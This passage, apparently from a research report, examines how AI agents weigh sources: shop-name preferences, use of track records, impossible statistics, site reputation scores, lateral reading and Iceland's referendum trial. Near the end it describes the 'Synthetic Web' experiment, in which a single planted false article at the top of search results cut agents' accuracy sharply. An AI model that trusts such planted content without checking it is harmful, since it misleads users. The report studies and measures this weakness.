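They tested this with invented shops such as Kelto. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding them for choosing the product that met one more requirement than the other. When a target shop supplied the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose it over an equally good product 70% to 75% of the time. When it supplied the better product in 20% of the pairs, they chose it about a quarter of the time, and with an even split they had no preference. Balanced training also removed an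 existing preference for Amazon. These experiments show that training can produce a source preference, but not that existing preferences arose this way. Song and colleagues add that a preference could grow if agents' choices became training data for later models.

The other explanation is that an agent uses the name to fill gaps in what it knows. In one case, a user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither search result gave a price. The agent chose the one from Walmart, partly because of "typical Walmart pricing". To test this, Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both items in such pairs. All five models then chose the preferred shop 3 to 28 points less often. They still chose it more than half the time, so missing prices can account for only part of the preference.

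Telling the models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices had almost no effect on their preference, but telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap reduced it in every model, by 7 to 23 points. This is of limited practical use, since a developer would have to know which shop the agent avoids, and the replacement belief might be false. Khan and colleagues similarly found that an instruction to ignore outlets' names failed, but that asking GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price when choosing among Amazon sellers raised how often it chose the cheapest from 48% to 70%. Models seem to follow instructions to use a particular kind of evidence more readily than instructions to disregard a name.

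### Recognising a good record without using it

Famous names carry many associations. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (October 2026) instead used fictional sources in *What Counts as Evidence?* and gave models each source's track record. Two observers contradict each other, and the model has to decide which account to accept. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two records, leaving everything else unchanged, and measured how much the models' choices changed. In a separate conversation, they asked the model which observer had the better record.

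If only two answers are possible and nothing else separates the reports, a model should choose the answer from the observer with the better record. If the past success rates are exact, the odds in that observer's favour are (7/8 × 1/2) ÷ (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. Eight reports are a small sample, so the true odds are less certain, but they still favour the same observer. A model that used the records fully would therefore change its answer whenever the records were swapped.

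| Model | Identifies the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could tell which observer had the better record, but they ranged from using this knowledge fully to not using it at all. GPT-6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.4 suggests that newer models may do better, although Qwen3.8-27B made no use of the records despite being newer than two other Qwen models in the test. A model with a low score may still respond to other evidence. GPT-5.4, for example, responded strongly to whether reports came from separate observations. Some models also responded to things that should not matter. Changing the order of the reports moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points.

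Zhang and colleagues got some models to use the records. Restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to about 26. Listing the facts in a ledger and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. The same treatment had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A developer who gives an agent stored track records should therefore test whether they change its answers, since a correct summary of the records is little evidence that the agent uses them.

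### Impossible statistics

An agent can also judge a source by its statements about its methods. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026), Pradhan and Goley tested whether six models check such statements or merely respond to their scientific style. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1.

Each model read a simulated workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave its own estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay with it. Three sources give figures averaging about 82%, while an analyst says 49%. The analyst describes a study of 2,400 customers and gives a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to show how far chance in the sampling could have moved the result. The interval runs from 46% to 52% in the valid version, but only from 48.97%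 to 49.03% in the fabricated one.

No sample of 2,400 customers can give such a precise result. Each customer makes up about 0.04% of the sample, so the whole interval is less than two customers wide. For a simple random sample, the usual formula for the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 2,400) = 0.020

The interval should therefore extend about 2 points either side of 49%, not 0.03 points. The valid interval is slightly wider than that, which is plausible because the analyst also corrected for comparing several groups of customers. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a margin of 0.03 points would require more than ten million customers.

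When the analyst disagreed with the other three, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 68% of the way from their average to the analyst's figure if the statistics were valid, and 67% if they were impossible. GPT-5.4 moved 58% and 48% of the way, respectively. Much of this shift came from the description of the method, which was sound in both versions, so Pradhan and Goley measured how much the statistics added to the shift. Across models and scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones.

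The models could usually find the flaw when they reviewed the analyst's message by itself, but this depended on the scenario. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In a public health scenario, the analyst reported a correlation too high for such noisy measurements. Five models caught this in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 caught it in only 20%. In a marketing scenario, no model caught the flaw in more than 23% of reviews. The analyst had compared seven regions with adverts to seven without, and reported a p-value of 0.00003. The test the analyst needed cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, because there are only 3,432 ways to divide the regions into those two groups of seven.

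A breakdown for Claude Opus 4.5 shows why the scenarios should be considered separately. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' combined influence on the model's estimate.

| Scenario | Flaw caught in isolation | No statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Marketing | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
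| Public health | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention scenario, the impossible interval neither raised nor lowered Opus 4.5's trust in the analyst. Trust should have fallen, because an analyst who reports an impossible result deserves less trust than one who reports no interval. The marketing result may show only that the model did not know the relevant statistics. The public health result is the best evidence for Pradhan and Goley's conclusion, because Opus 4.5 could nearly always identify the flaw and still gave the analyst more influence when the flaw was present.

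Some models noticed the problem during the task and carried on. Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow interval "suspicious" in its reasoning, but decided to give the analyst significant weight anyway and estimated 52% to 55%. The comparison with isolated review is limited because the models were explicitly told to review the statistics in isolation. The difference may therefore reflect their instructions as well as the presence of other sources.

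Pradhan and Goley tried adding such instructions to the group chat. Advice to think critically had little effect. Telling the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent made them rely less on the impossible figures, but usually less on valid ones too. Sonnet 4.5's reliance on the analyst fell by 15 points with impossible statistics and by 17 with valid ones. A checklist naming the exact errors also lowered Sonnet's trust in both, and raised the two open models' trust in both. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective judgement. This seems slightly too strong for Opus 4.5, whose reliance on the analyst fell by 24 points for impossible statistics and only 5 for valid ones after the instruction to verify. A general warning is still risky, because it can make an agent reject good evidence.

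### When is a source preference an error?

Preferring a source for its name makes sense when the name is evidence of something relevant that the agent cannot see for itself. Song and colleagues found that the sites their agents preferred also tended to offer items that met more of the users' requirements, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 among the 20 most common sites. Liao and Cao (July 2026) found something similar for news in *Brand-as-Memory*. They showed a model screenshots of the same articles under the names of eight news outlets, and the model's ratings correlated at 0.88 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. However, the model overrated the *Daily Mail*, placing it above the *Daily Mirror*. Eight outlets are also too few to measure the match precisely.

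Liao and Cao also found that the outlet's name affected the rating about 1.8 times as much as whether the article was well sourced. They had asked the model whether the screenshot showed a credible news *source*, and for that question an outlet's long record should count for more than one article. The same weighting would be much harder to justify if the model had to decide whether a particular claim in the article was true.

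How much a name should count also depends on what else the agent knows. If a shop is usually cheap and the search result gives no price, it is reasonable to guess that its shirt costs less than $50. Once the price is visible, the agent no longer needs the shop's name to judge it. The agent might still have good reason to prefer the shop, such as better delivery or fewer counterfeits, so Song and colleagues' matched pairs do not prove that every preference they measured was a mistake. But it is a mistake to choose an item that plainly fails a requirement because it comes from a favoured shop, unless the user cares more about the shop than the requirement.

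The same reasoning applies to factual claims. A good track record might justify odds of 7 to 1 in favour of a source, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, but sufficiently strong evidence in the text should reverse them. An agent is wrong to change its trust when only the wording of a name changes, or to keep it the same when the source's record gets much worse. These errors are easier to demonstrate than an excessive preference for famous sites, because the tester doesn't need to know exactly how reliable each site is.

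Better evidence can make many of these preferences irrelevant. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the dispute, the five commercial models in their main comparison were right at least 97% of the time, even though they had weighed the sources very differently before. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 5 in August. When looking up a colour code in a simple task, the model accepted a wrong, unsupported code from a retrieved record in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. Labelling the record "unchecked" did not reduce the errors. But when Opus 5 had a tool for checking the code in a separate run, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and made no mistakes.

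## How well does a site's reputation predict whether its claims are true?

A research agent often has to choose among ten search results before it has read any of them, and the site is the easiest thing to judge them by. An agent that relies on domain authority decides how much to trust a whole website based on its links, ratings or type (such as .gov), and extends that trust to every page on it. Looking up a score takes almost no effort, and a good score can pool the judgements of many people who know the site better than the agent does.

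Judging claims by a site's reputation should work fairly well. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that journalistic standards differ systematically between sites, so the news agency Reuters generally produces better content than the conspiracy site Infowars. An outlet's editors and corrections policy affect most of what it publishes. Rating sites is also far less work than rating pages, and fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what appears online each day. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) calls ratings of individual articles preferable, but notes that tens of thousands of them are hard to rate by hand.

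### Scores from links and scores from facts

Google built its search engine on PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and each page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to:

PageRank of p = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of (PageRank of q ÷ number of links on q)

The sum covers every page q that links to p. N is the total number of pages, and d is usually 0.85. If somebody follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page, a page's PageRank is the share of their visits that go to it. A computer finds the scores by starting with equal ones and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

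PageRank's formula doesn't include any measure of truth. People link to pages they find useful, but also to pages that amuse or outrage them. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) points out that PageRank may not capture whether content is accurate or what its author intended. In a variant called TrustRank, people choose seed pages they consider trustworthy, and all the random jumps go to those pages. Pages a link or two away from a seed then score higher than pages far from any seed. This helps expose spam sites that link mainly to one another, but the scores depend heavily on who chose the seeds.

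In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried to measure accuracy directly by scoring each source on the probability that a fact it states is correct. They used software to extract 2.8 billion simple facts from the web, such as a person's nationality. The problem is circular, because judging which sources are accurate requires knowing which facts are true, and the evidence for those facts comes from the sources.

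Their method starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time, and then alternates between two steps. The first estimates how probable each fact is, given who states it. Suppose four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. If A is a source's accuracy and there are n possible wrong answers, then a source's statement favours its own answer over any particular rival by a likelihood ratio of:

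A ÷ ((1 − A)/n)

With A at 0.8 and n at 10, the ratio is 40. Two of the American pages cancel out the two Kenyan ones, and the remaining two favour "American" by 40 × 40, or 1,600 to 1, if the pages are independent. The second step resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states, which lowers the scores of the two Kenyan pages. The computer then repeats both steps. The full method also estimates how often the software misread a page, because these misreadings were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. If most pages repeat the same mistake, the method will raise their accuracy scores. Dong and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the starting accuracies from an existing database of facts.

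The researchers compared the new accuracy scores with PageRank for 2,000 random websites and found the two almost unrelated. They also checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the sampled facts were trivial, off-topic or badly extracted, and none failed for stating falsehoods. Yet only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, of 15 popular gossip sites the researchers looked up, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

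The web has changed since 2015, and accuracy about nationalities is weak evidence of accuracy about drug interactions. Still, the 2015 study is one of the few large comparisons between a site's reputation and the accuracy of its claims, and it found almost no relationship. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) suggests that popularity still strongly affects which outlets appear in Google's news results. It found that the few outlets that supplied half the results in the UK and the US had better expert ratings than the rest, but after accounting for popularity, an outlet's rating no longer helped predict how often it appeared.

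### What expert ratings measure

Rating services employ people to assess sites. NewsGuard scores news websites out of 100 on nine criteria. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, these include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and a score below 60 marks a site as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale. *Decoding the News Media Diet of Disinformation Spreaders* says the service's raters review several headlines and stories, then give the whole domain one rating. Both services mainly assess how an outlet works, and neither score is the percentage of its statements that are true.

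Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 sites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The raters agreed well about the highest- and lowest-rated sites but less well about those in between. On a common scale from 0 to 1, NewsGuard gave the *Chicago Tribune* 0.92, while a group of professional fact-checkers gave it 0.58. Media Bias/Fact Check gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.75, while the same fact-checkers gave it 0.03.

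The same cut-off can give very different results in different sets of ratings. A threshold of 0.60 would mark 80% of the sites in the fact-checkers' set as unreliable but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, partly because the two rated different sites. Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into a single score, which reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks. But it can't remove a bias that all the raters share, so agreement among them doesn't show that they are right. Liao and Cao, who used Media Bias/Fact Check to grade a model, describe its ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treat them as one professional standard rather than as the truth.

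Many sites have no rating. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found combined scores for 71.5% of the news sites that AI search systems cited. In the audit of Google's news results, only 41% of British and American outlets had a score, and most Brazilian ones had none. An agent that uses ratings needs a rule for unrated sites, and treating them as unreliable would exclude many specialist and local sources.

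It is also unclear how much good ratings improve an agent's answers. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave three models real questions from chatbot users and used an automated fact-checker to score the models' answers to the factual questions.

| Model, with web search | Rated sources with high credibility | Factual accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.896 |
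| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 0.852 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.2% | 0.916 |

Gemini used the smallest share of highly rated sources and gave the most accurate answers. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and accuracy also depends on what a model learned in training and how well it interprets its sources. But a developer could not have used the source ratings to rank these models by accuracy.

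### Language models as raters

A model could fill the gaps by rating sites itself. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, updated 2025) tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models were given only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or give −1 if they didn't know the site.

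On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with expert ratings. Because the models tend to share their mistakes, getting the same answer from three of them is weaker evidence about a site than it seems. Among models from the same company, the larger ones declined to rate more sites, while the smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. An agent that made this mistake would judge medical advice by an animal charity's reputation.

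Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models more information, namely the homepage text of 2,302 news outlets. NewsGuard rated about half of the outlets reliable. The models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B, correctly identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable ones. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of them unreliable. All three were also more likely to rate a reliable outlet unreliable if it leaned right. Yang and Menczer similarly found that models' ratings favoured liberal outlets compared with the experts' ratings.

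Giving the models an outlet's homepage made surprisingly little difference. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.85 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Much of the models' skill seems to come from what they learned about outlets in training. If so, their judgments would be slow to reflect a change in an outlet's ownership or a decline in its quality.

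Loru and colleagues also asked the models for the words that justified each rating. The models often gave "local news", "neutral tone" and "transparency" for reliable outlets, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. When they had to pick words from the homepage, "Trump" was among the most common for unreliable outlets. These explanations may not reflect what drove the ratings, but most concern tone and subject, which a careful propagandist can control. The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compared six models with experts and other people, and suggests that models may rely on word associations even where their ratings match the experts'. Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* reports that people in the study relied more on rhetoric, style and emotion, which can also mislead.

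In a further test, Loru and colleagues turned Gemini and GPT into agents that could open pages, search the web and ask a second model to analyse text. The agents had to rate 71 outlets without using prior knowledge or looking up human ratings. They had no time limit but still did little research. Gemini examined particular articles for 21% of the outlets and searched the web for 23%. For GPT, the figures were 33% and 20%. The agents checked transparency most often, which is easy to judge from a homepage, but an outlet can name its owners and editors and still publish false stories. These models are now old, and current agents may be more thorough. The test also did not establish whether more research made the agents' ratings more accurate.

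### A trial before Iceland's referendum

The most detailed test of source selection in a real service comes from Iceland. Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland website, answers the public's questions about the European Union (EU). Before a referendum planned for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks on joining the EU, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for an AI system to answer such questions.

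They generated 287 questions from the public debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice. In one mode, the model could use only about 670 articles that experts had written for the site between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the open web and chose what to cite. Five social science students with a background in European affairs made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. The students scored each answer on seven criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

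| | Open web | Curated collection |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 91.5% | 48.5% |
| Of those, publishable with minor edits | 72% | 87% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 35% | 6% |

The last row needs care because the reviewers could flag a curated article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Even so, 35% of web answers (65 of 187) is a high figure, and 87 of the 110 flags on web sources were for untrustworthiness. The share is smaller when counted by source, as the reviewers flagged about 10% of the sources cited. Most flags were one student's opinion, because only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer.

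When the curated collection failed, it was usually because it didn't cover the question. In those cases, the model usually reported the gap instead of guessing. When the collection did cover the question, answers based on it were about as accurate as those based on the web, and the reviewers judged more of them to be nearly ready to publish.

Bad sources were hard to detect from the answers. Web answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others, kept to the question about as often, and showed no statistically clear excess of invented material. Reviewers' comments mostly concerned the kind of source, with the most objections to partisan outlets (17 comments), opinion pieces (16) and second-hand reports where the original was available (15). The system also neglected a strong source, the public broadcaster RÚV, which is the country's most widely used news source but appeared in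 none of the 287 web answers.

### Advice and enforcement

The web answers had these problems even though the developers had given the model a list of trusted domains, from EU institutions and Iceland's parliament to Reuters, and told it to favour them over blogs, opinion columns and unfamiliar outlets. When Einarsson and colleagues reran the questions with and without this part of the prompt, 21% of citations went to listed sites with it and 12% without it. Even with the list, almost four in five citations went elsewhere. Some of these were legitimate, because the instruction allowed other reputable sources where the list fell short.

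Anthropic reported the same problem in June 2025. Early agents in its multi-agent research system chose content farms, which mass-produce pages to rank well in searches, over better sources. An instruction in the prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but the Icelandic result suggests that developers should then count what the agent cites, under the exact conditions of use. In the experiment on the list, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it, although the service had never cited RÚV. The experiment and the service used the same model and questions and a nearly identical prompt. They differed only in the format the model used to report its citations and in their dates, which were a few days apart.

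A developer can instead enforce an allowlist by removing all other sites from the search results or stopping the agent from opening them. The agent then can't stray from the list, but any mistake in the list affects every answer. RÚV was missing from the Icelandic list, so strict enforcement would have blocked the country's main news source. The list did include doi.org, which redirects to papers in both weak and strong journals.

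Enforcing a list of sites also limits which questions an agent can answer. The curated collection is an extreme case because nobody had updated it since 2013, and a list of live government and news sites would let an agent answer many more. A strict list suits a service where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, such as one that gives drug doses, provided that the agent admits when it finds nothing. For open-ended research, an agent could search the listed sites first and search elsewhere only if they don't provide enough information, telling the user when it does. Einarsson and colleagues propose something similar for their own service, in which web answers would also draw on its archive. They are wary of enforced lists because whoever maintains one has a great deal of editorial power.

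### One site, several track records

Even an accurate site-wide score can be badly wrong about a particular page. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 statements from a news site and finds that 95% are true, but that the site is much weaker on nutrition:

| Subject | Statements checked | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everything else | 950 | 920 | 97% |
| Whole site | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

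If a site is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on nutrition, an agent that applies the overall figure to nutrition will expect one false claim in 20 and get eight. If the claims were as likely to be true as false beforehand, the 95% record corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19 and the 60% record to a ratio of 1.5. An agent that initially gave a nutrition claim a 20% chance of being true would therefore raise it to 83% based on the site's overall record, but to only 27% based on its nutrition record.

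The overall score also barely reflects the problem. If all 50 nutrition statements had been true, the site would have scored 97% instead of 95%, and a rater who reads several headlines and stories would not notice the difference. An agent's questions also aren't spread evenly across what a site publishes, so for a user who asks only about nutrition, the relevant accuracy is always 60%.

In the Icelandic study, reviewers flagged Vísir eight times, although it is a mainstream news site that 61% of the public rate as politically independent. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public, which Vísir publishes in a separate section. A low score for Vísir would penalise its journalists, while a high one would extend their reputation to anyone who sends in an article. The problem is worse on platforms such as YouTube, Medium and WordPress, where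 almost anyone can publish. Lin and colleagues left these out of their analysis because they are not usually considered news sites.

Site scores can also be too low for individual pages. Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often reprint stories from better sources, such as the Associated Press. One of the Icelandic reviewers hesitated over a personal blog that cited no references but was written by an expert with long experience. Another flagged a source when an answer used it for facts, but found it very suitable in a different answer that used it to show what people were saying in the debate.

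An agent could score sections, authors or topics separately, but it would soon run short of data. In Dong and colleagues' collection, 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts each, so they pooled pages that had too few facts with others from the same site. Pooling reduced the method's average error from 0.105 to 0.090 when it began with no outside information about which facts were true, but slightly increased the error, from 0.054 to 0.059, when it began with known facts. The generality problem therefore has a partly practical answer, since an agent gains less from treating pages as one site when it knows more about the particular pages.

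Blending the site's overall record with its nutrition record, with the same weight of 20 statements as in the health agency example, gives an estimate of 70% for nutrition. That is still somewhat too high, but much closer than 95%. Where nobody has checked the site on the topic, a site score remains a reasonable way to decide which results to open first. Once the agent opens a page, it can see the page's author, section and evidence, and should rely less on the score.

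## What does an agent gain by checking who is behind a page?

A site's reputation is little help when an agent has never heard of the site and nobody has rated it. The agent can still read laterally, as professional fact checkers do when they open new browser tabs beside the original page to find out who is behind it. Vertical readers stay on the page and judge it by its content and appearance.

In the best-known study of the technique, done at Stanford University, Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people judge live websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten fact checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants could go anywhere online and thought aloud as they worked. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*, Wineburg calls the sample "the opposite of a random sample", because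 he and McGrew had expected all three groups to do well.

### Two groups of paediatricians

In one task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two articles about bullying. One was on the site of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other was on the site of the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to treat any group of pupils as especially at risk, although several studies had found that gay pupils were more likely to be bullied. The article looked like a scientific paper, with an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references.

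| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the Academy more reliable | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 25 |
| Average score for assessing the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Left the College's article | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 16 of 25 |
| Average time before leaving | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |

Most of the other historians thought both sites were reliable, while 15 of the 25 students preferred the College. Seven historians commented on the references, usually as a reason to trust a site. One student took the site's .org address as a hint that a government agency had subsidised it.

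One fact checker looked at the College's article for eight seconds, then searched for the organisation's name and read its Wikipedia entry. When he returned to the article after about 80 seconds, he noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and recognised what it referred to. He said he would have missed this if he had only read the article. Many students also left the page, but they tended to click on links that interested them and learned little about the College.

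A second task used minimumwage.com, which carried an article arguing against higher minimum wages. According to its "About" page, the site was a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both, and neither site mentioned this. All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm or its founder, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians and 40% of the students also did so, but took about twice as long.

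When asked who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security, students found a name in 1 minute 42 seconds on average and fact checkers in 2 minutes 8 seconds, but the fact checkers scored 3.6 out of 4 for the quality of their evidence, against 2.3 for the students. The fact checkers read through the search results before choosing one, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. One spent nearly 20 seconds on the results page and skipped the first three results, which all came from the organisation behind the lawsuit.

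The groups were small, and other websites might have produced different results. The scoring also favoured lateral readers. On the minimum wage task, participants earned points only for finding out who ran the site, so someone who spotted a flaw in the article's economics would have scored nothing for it. The study is good evidence that fact checkers are better at identifying who is behind a page, but it didn't measure whether they end up with more accurate beliefs about minimum wages.

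### What the sponsor's identity is worth

Likelihood ratios show why knowing who is behind a page should still help. Suppose an agent thinks a certain wage rise is as likely to reduce employment as not, and then finds a page claiming that it would. The page may come from an impartial institute or from a lobbying firm that would publish the claim almost regardless of the facts. The percentages in this table are invented.

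| Who published the page | Asserts the claim if true | Asserts the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial institute | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Lobbying firm | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Unknown, each equally likely | 87.5% | 55% | 1.6 | 61% |

An agent that doesn't check ends up at 61% whether the lobbyist or the institute is behind the page, so it trusts the lobbyist too much and the institute too little. Checking helps it avoid both mistakes. Identifying the lobbyist doesn't show that the claim is false, so the agent still needs evidence from another source.

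### Can people learn it?

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested a course of six class sessions and three homework assignments at a large public university in the United States. Four instructors each taught the course to some of their civics classes (136 students in total) and the usual syllabus to others (94 students).

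Before and after it, students judged four pieces of online content. Some were misleading, such as an article promoting baking soda as a cancer treatment. Others were sound but looked doubtful, such as a true story about a school district that armed its pupils with rocks. A student got the top mark, 4, for reading laterally and reaching the right verdict. At the start, only 7% of students did this on at least one problem, although they got 74% of a media literacy questionnaire right. Evidently, many people know that websites can mislead but don't act on that knowledge.

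| Problem in the final test | Top marks, taught students | Top marks, other students |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fake news | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Medical or science story | 24.3% | 0% |
| Claim from an interest group | 14.2% | 1.2% |

Brodsky and colleagues found that taught students had 5.66 times the odds of a higher mark (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 13.7), after adjusting for the instructor, earlier performance and homework. Each homework assignment attempted was associated with a further 1.62-fold increase in the odds. A taught student who attempted two assignments would therefore have about 15 times the odds of a similar untaught student (5.66 × 1.62 × 1.62), though the homework may not have caused the increase, since keen students may do more of it.

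The gains were large, but taught students still got top marks on only about one problem in four on average. The final test came just two weeks after the last lessons, so the effect may have faded later. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) reported a larger test in schools in *A District-Wide Field Study in High School Government Classes*. According to *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024), the lessons in that study significantly improved pupils' ability to judge the credibility of online content.

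### A procedure for an agent

Teachers often use a four-step version called SIFT. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) gives the steps as stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. A research agent could follow a similar procedure. The search counts below are rough estimates for one publisher.

| Step | Extra searches | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Find the publisher's name on the page or its "About" page | 0 | The agent already has a good record of this publisher on this subject |
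| Search for that name, excluding the publisher's own sites | 1 | Two unconnected sources agree on who runs it |
| Look for owners, funders and past corrections | 1 to 3 | A clear interest emerges, or a search adds nothing new |
| Return to the claim and look for the original evidence or better coverage | 1 to 2 | The agent can cite the better source instead |

The first step in checking who is behind a page rarely settles the question. One fact checker called the Employment Policies Institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful", but it gave her the name she needed for her next search.

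A search for information about a publisher should exclude the publisher's own sites, because an organisation usually writes more about itself than anyone else does. One historian investigating minimumwage.com searched for minimum wage.com, without quotation marks, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site. An agent can put the name in quotation marks and exclude the site from the search, but it should also exclude sister sites, because excluding only minimumwage.com would still have let through results from the Employment Policies Institute.

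The third step can take any number of searches. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) built a system that ran seven fixed searches on each news outlet, on topics such as ownership, funding and failed fact-checks. With these searches, GPT-3.5 recovered 26.1% of the facts in summaries written by Media Bias/Fact Check, compared with 22.7% from memory alone. The scoring method was imperfect, and gave the human summaries only 84.1% even when it compared them with themselves. The generated summaries most often left out the names of people and organisations. The models tested are now very old, and a current agent that chose its own follow-up searches would probably do better. In small trials, Schlichtkrull found that background summaries helped both people and models answer questions from conflicting sources.

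The procedure takes about three to six searches per publisher, so an answer that cites 20 unfamiliar publishers would need about 60 to 120. That is slow and expensive, and Onweller and colleagues found that the longest research runs produced the worst-supported citations. So an agent should check only the publishers its conclusion depends on. If the national drug regulator gives the maximum dose of a medicine, for example, it doesn't matter who owns a blog that repeats it. Storing the results would save work, as it would with track records, but each entry needs a date because ownership changes.

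### One false article at the top

Agents seem to do little of this checking on their own. The run in which GPT-4o trusted a single false article with 90% confidence was one of 70,440 in the *Synthetic Web* experiment (Shah and Ozgur, 2026). Shah and Ozgur generated four fictional worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote questions with known answers. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587. Six OpenAI models then answered each question ten times with normal search results and ten times with one false article added at the top of the first search. The accurate articles remained available, and the agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

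| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

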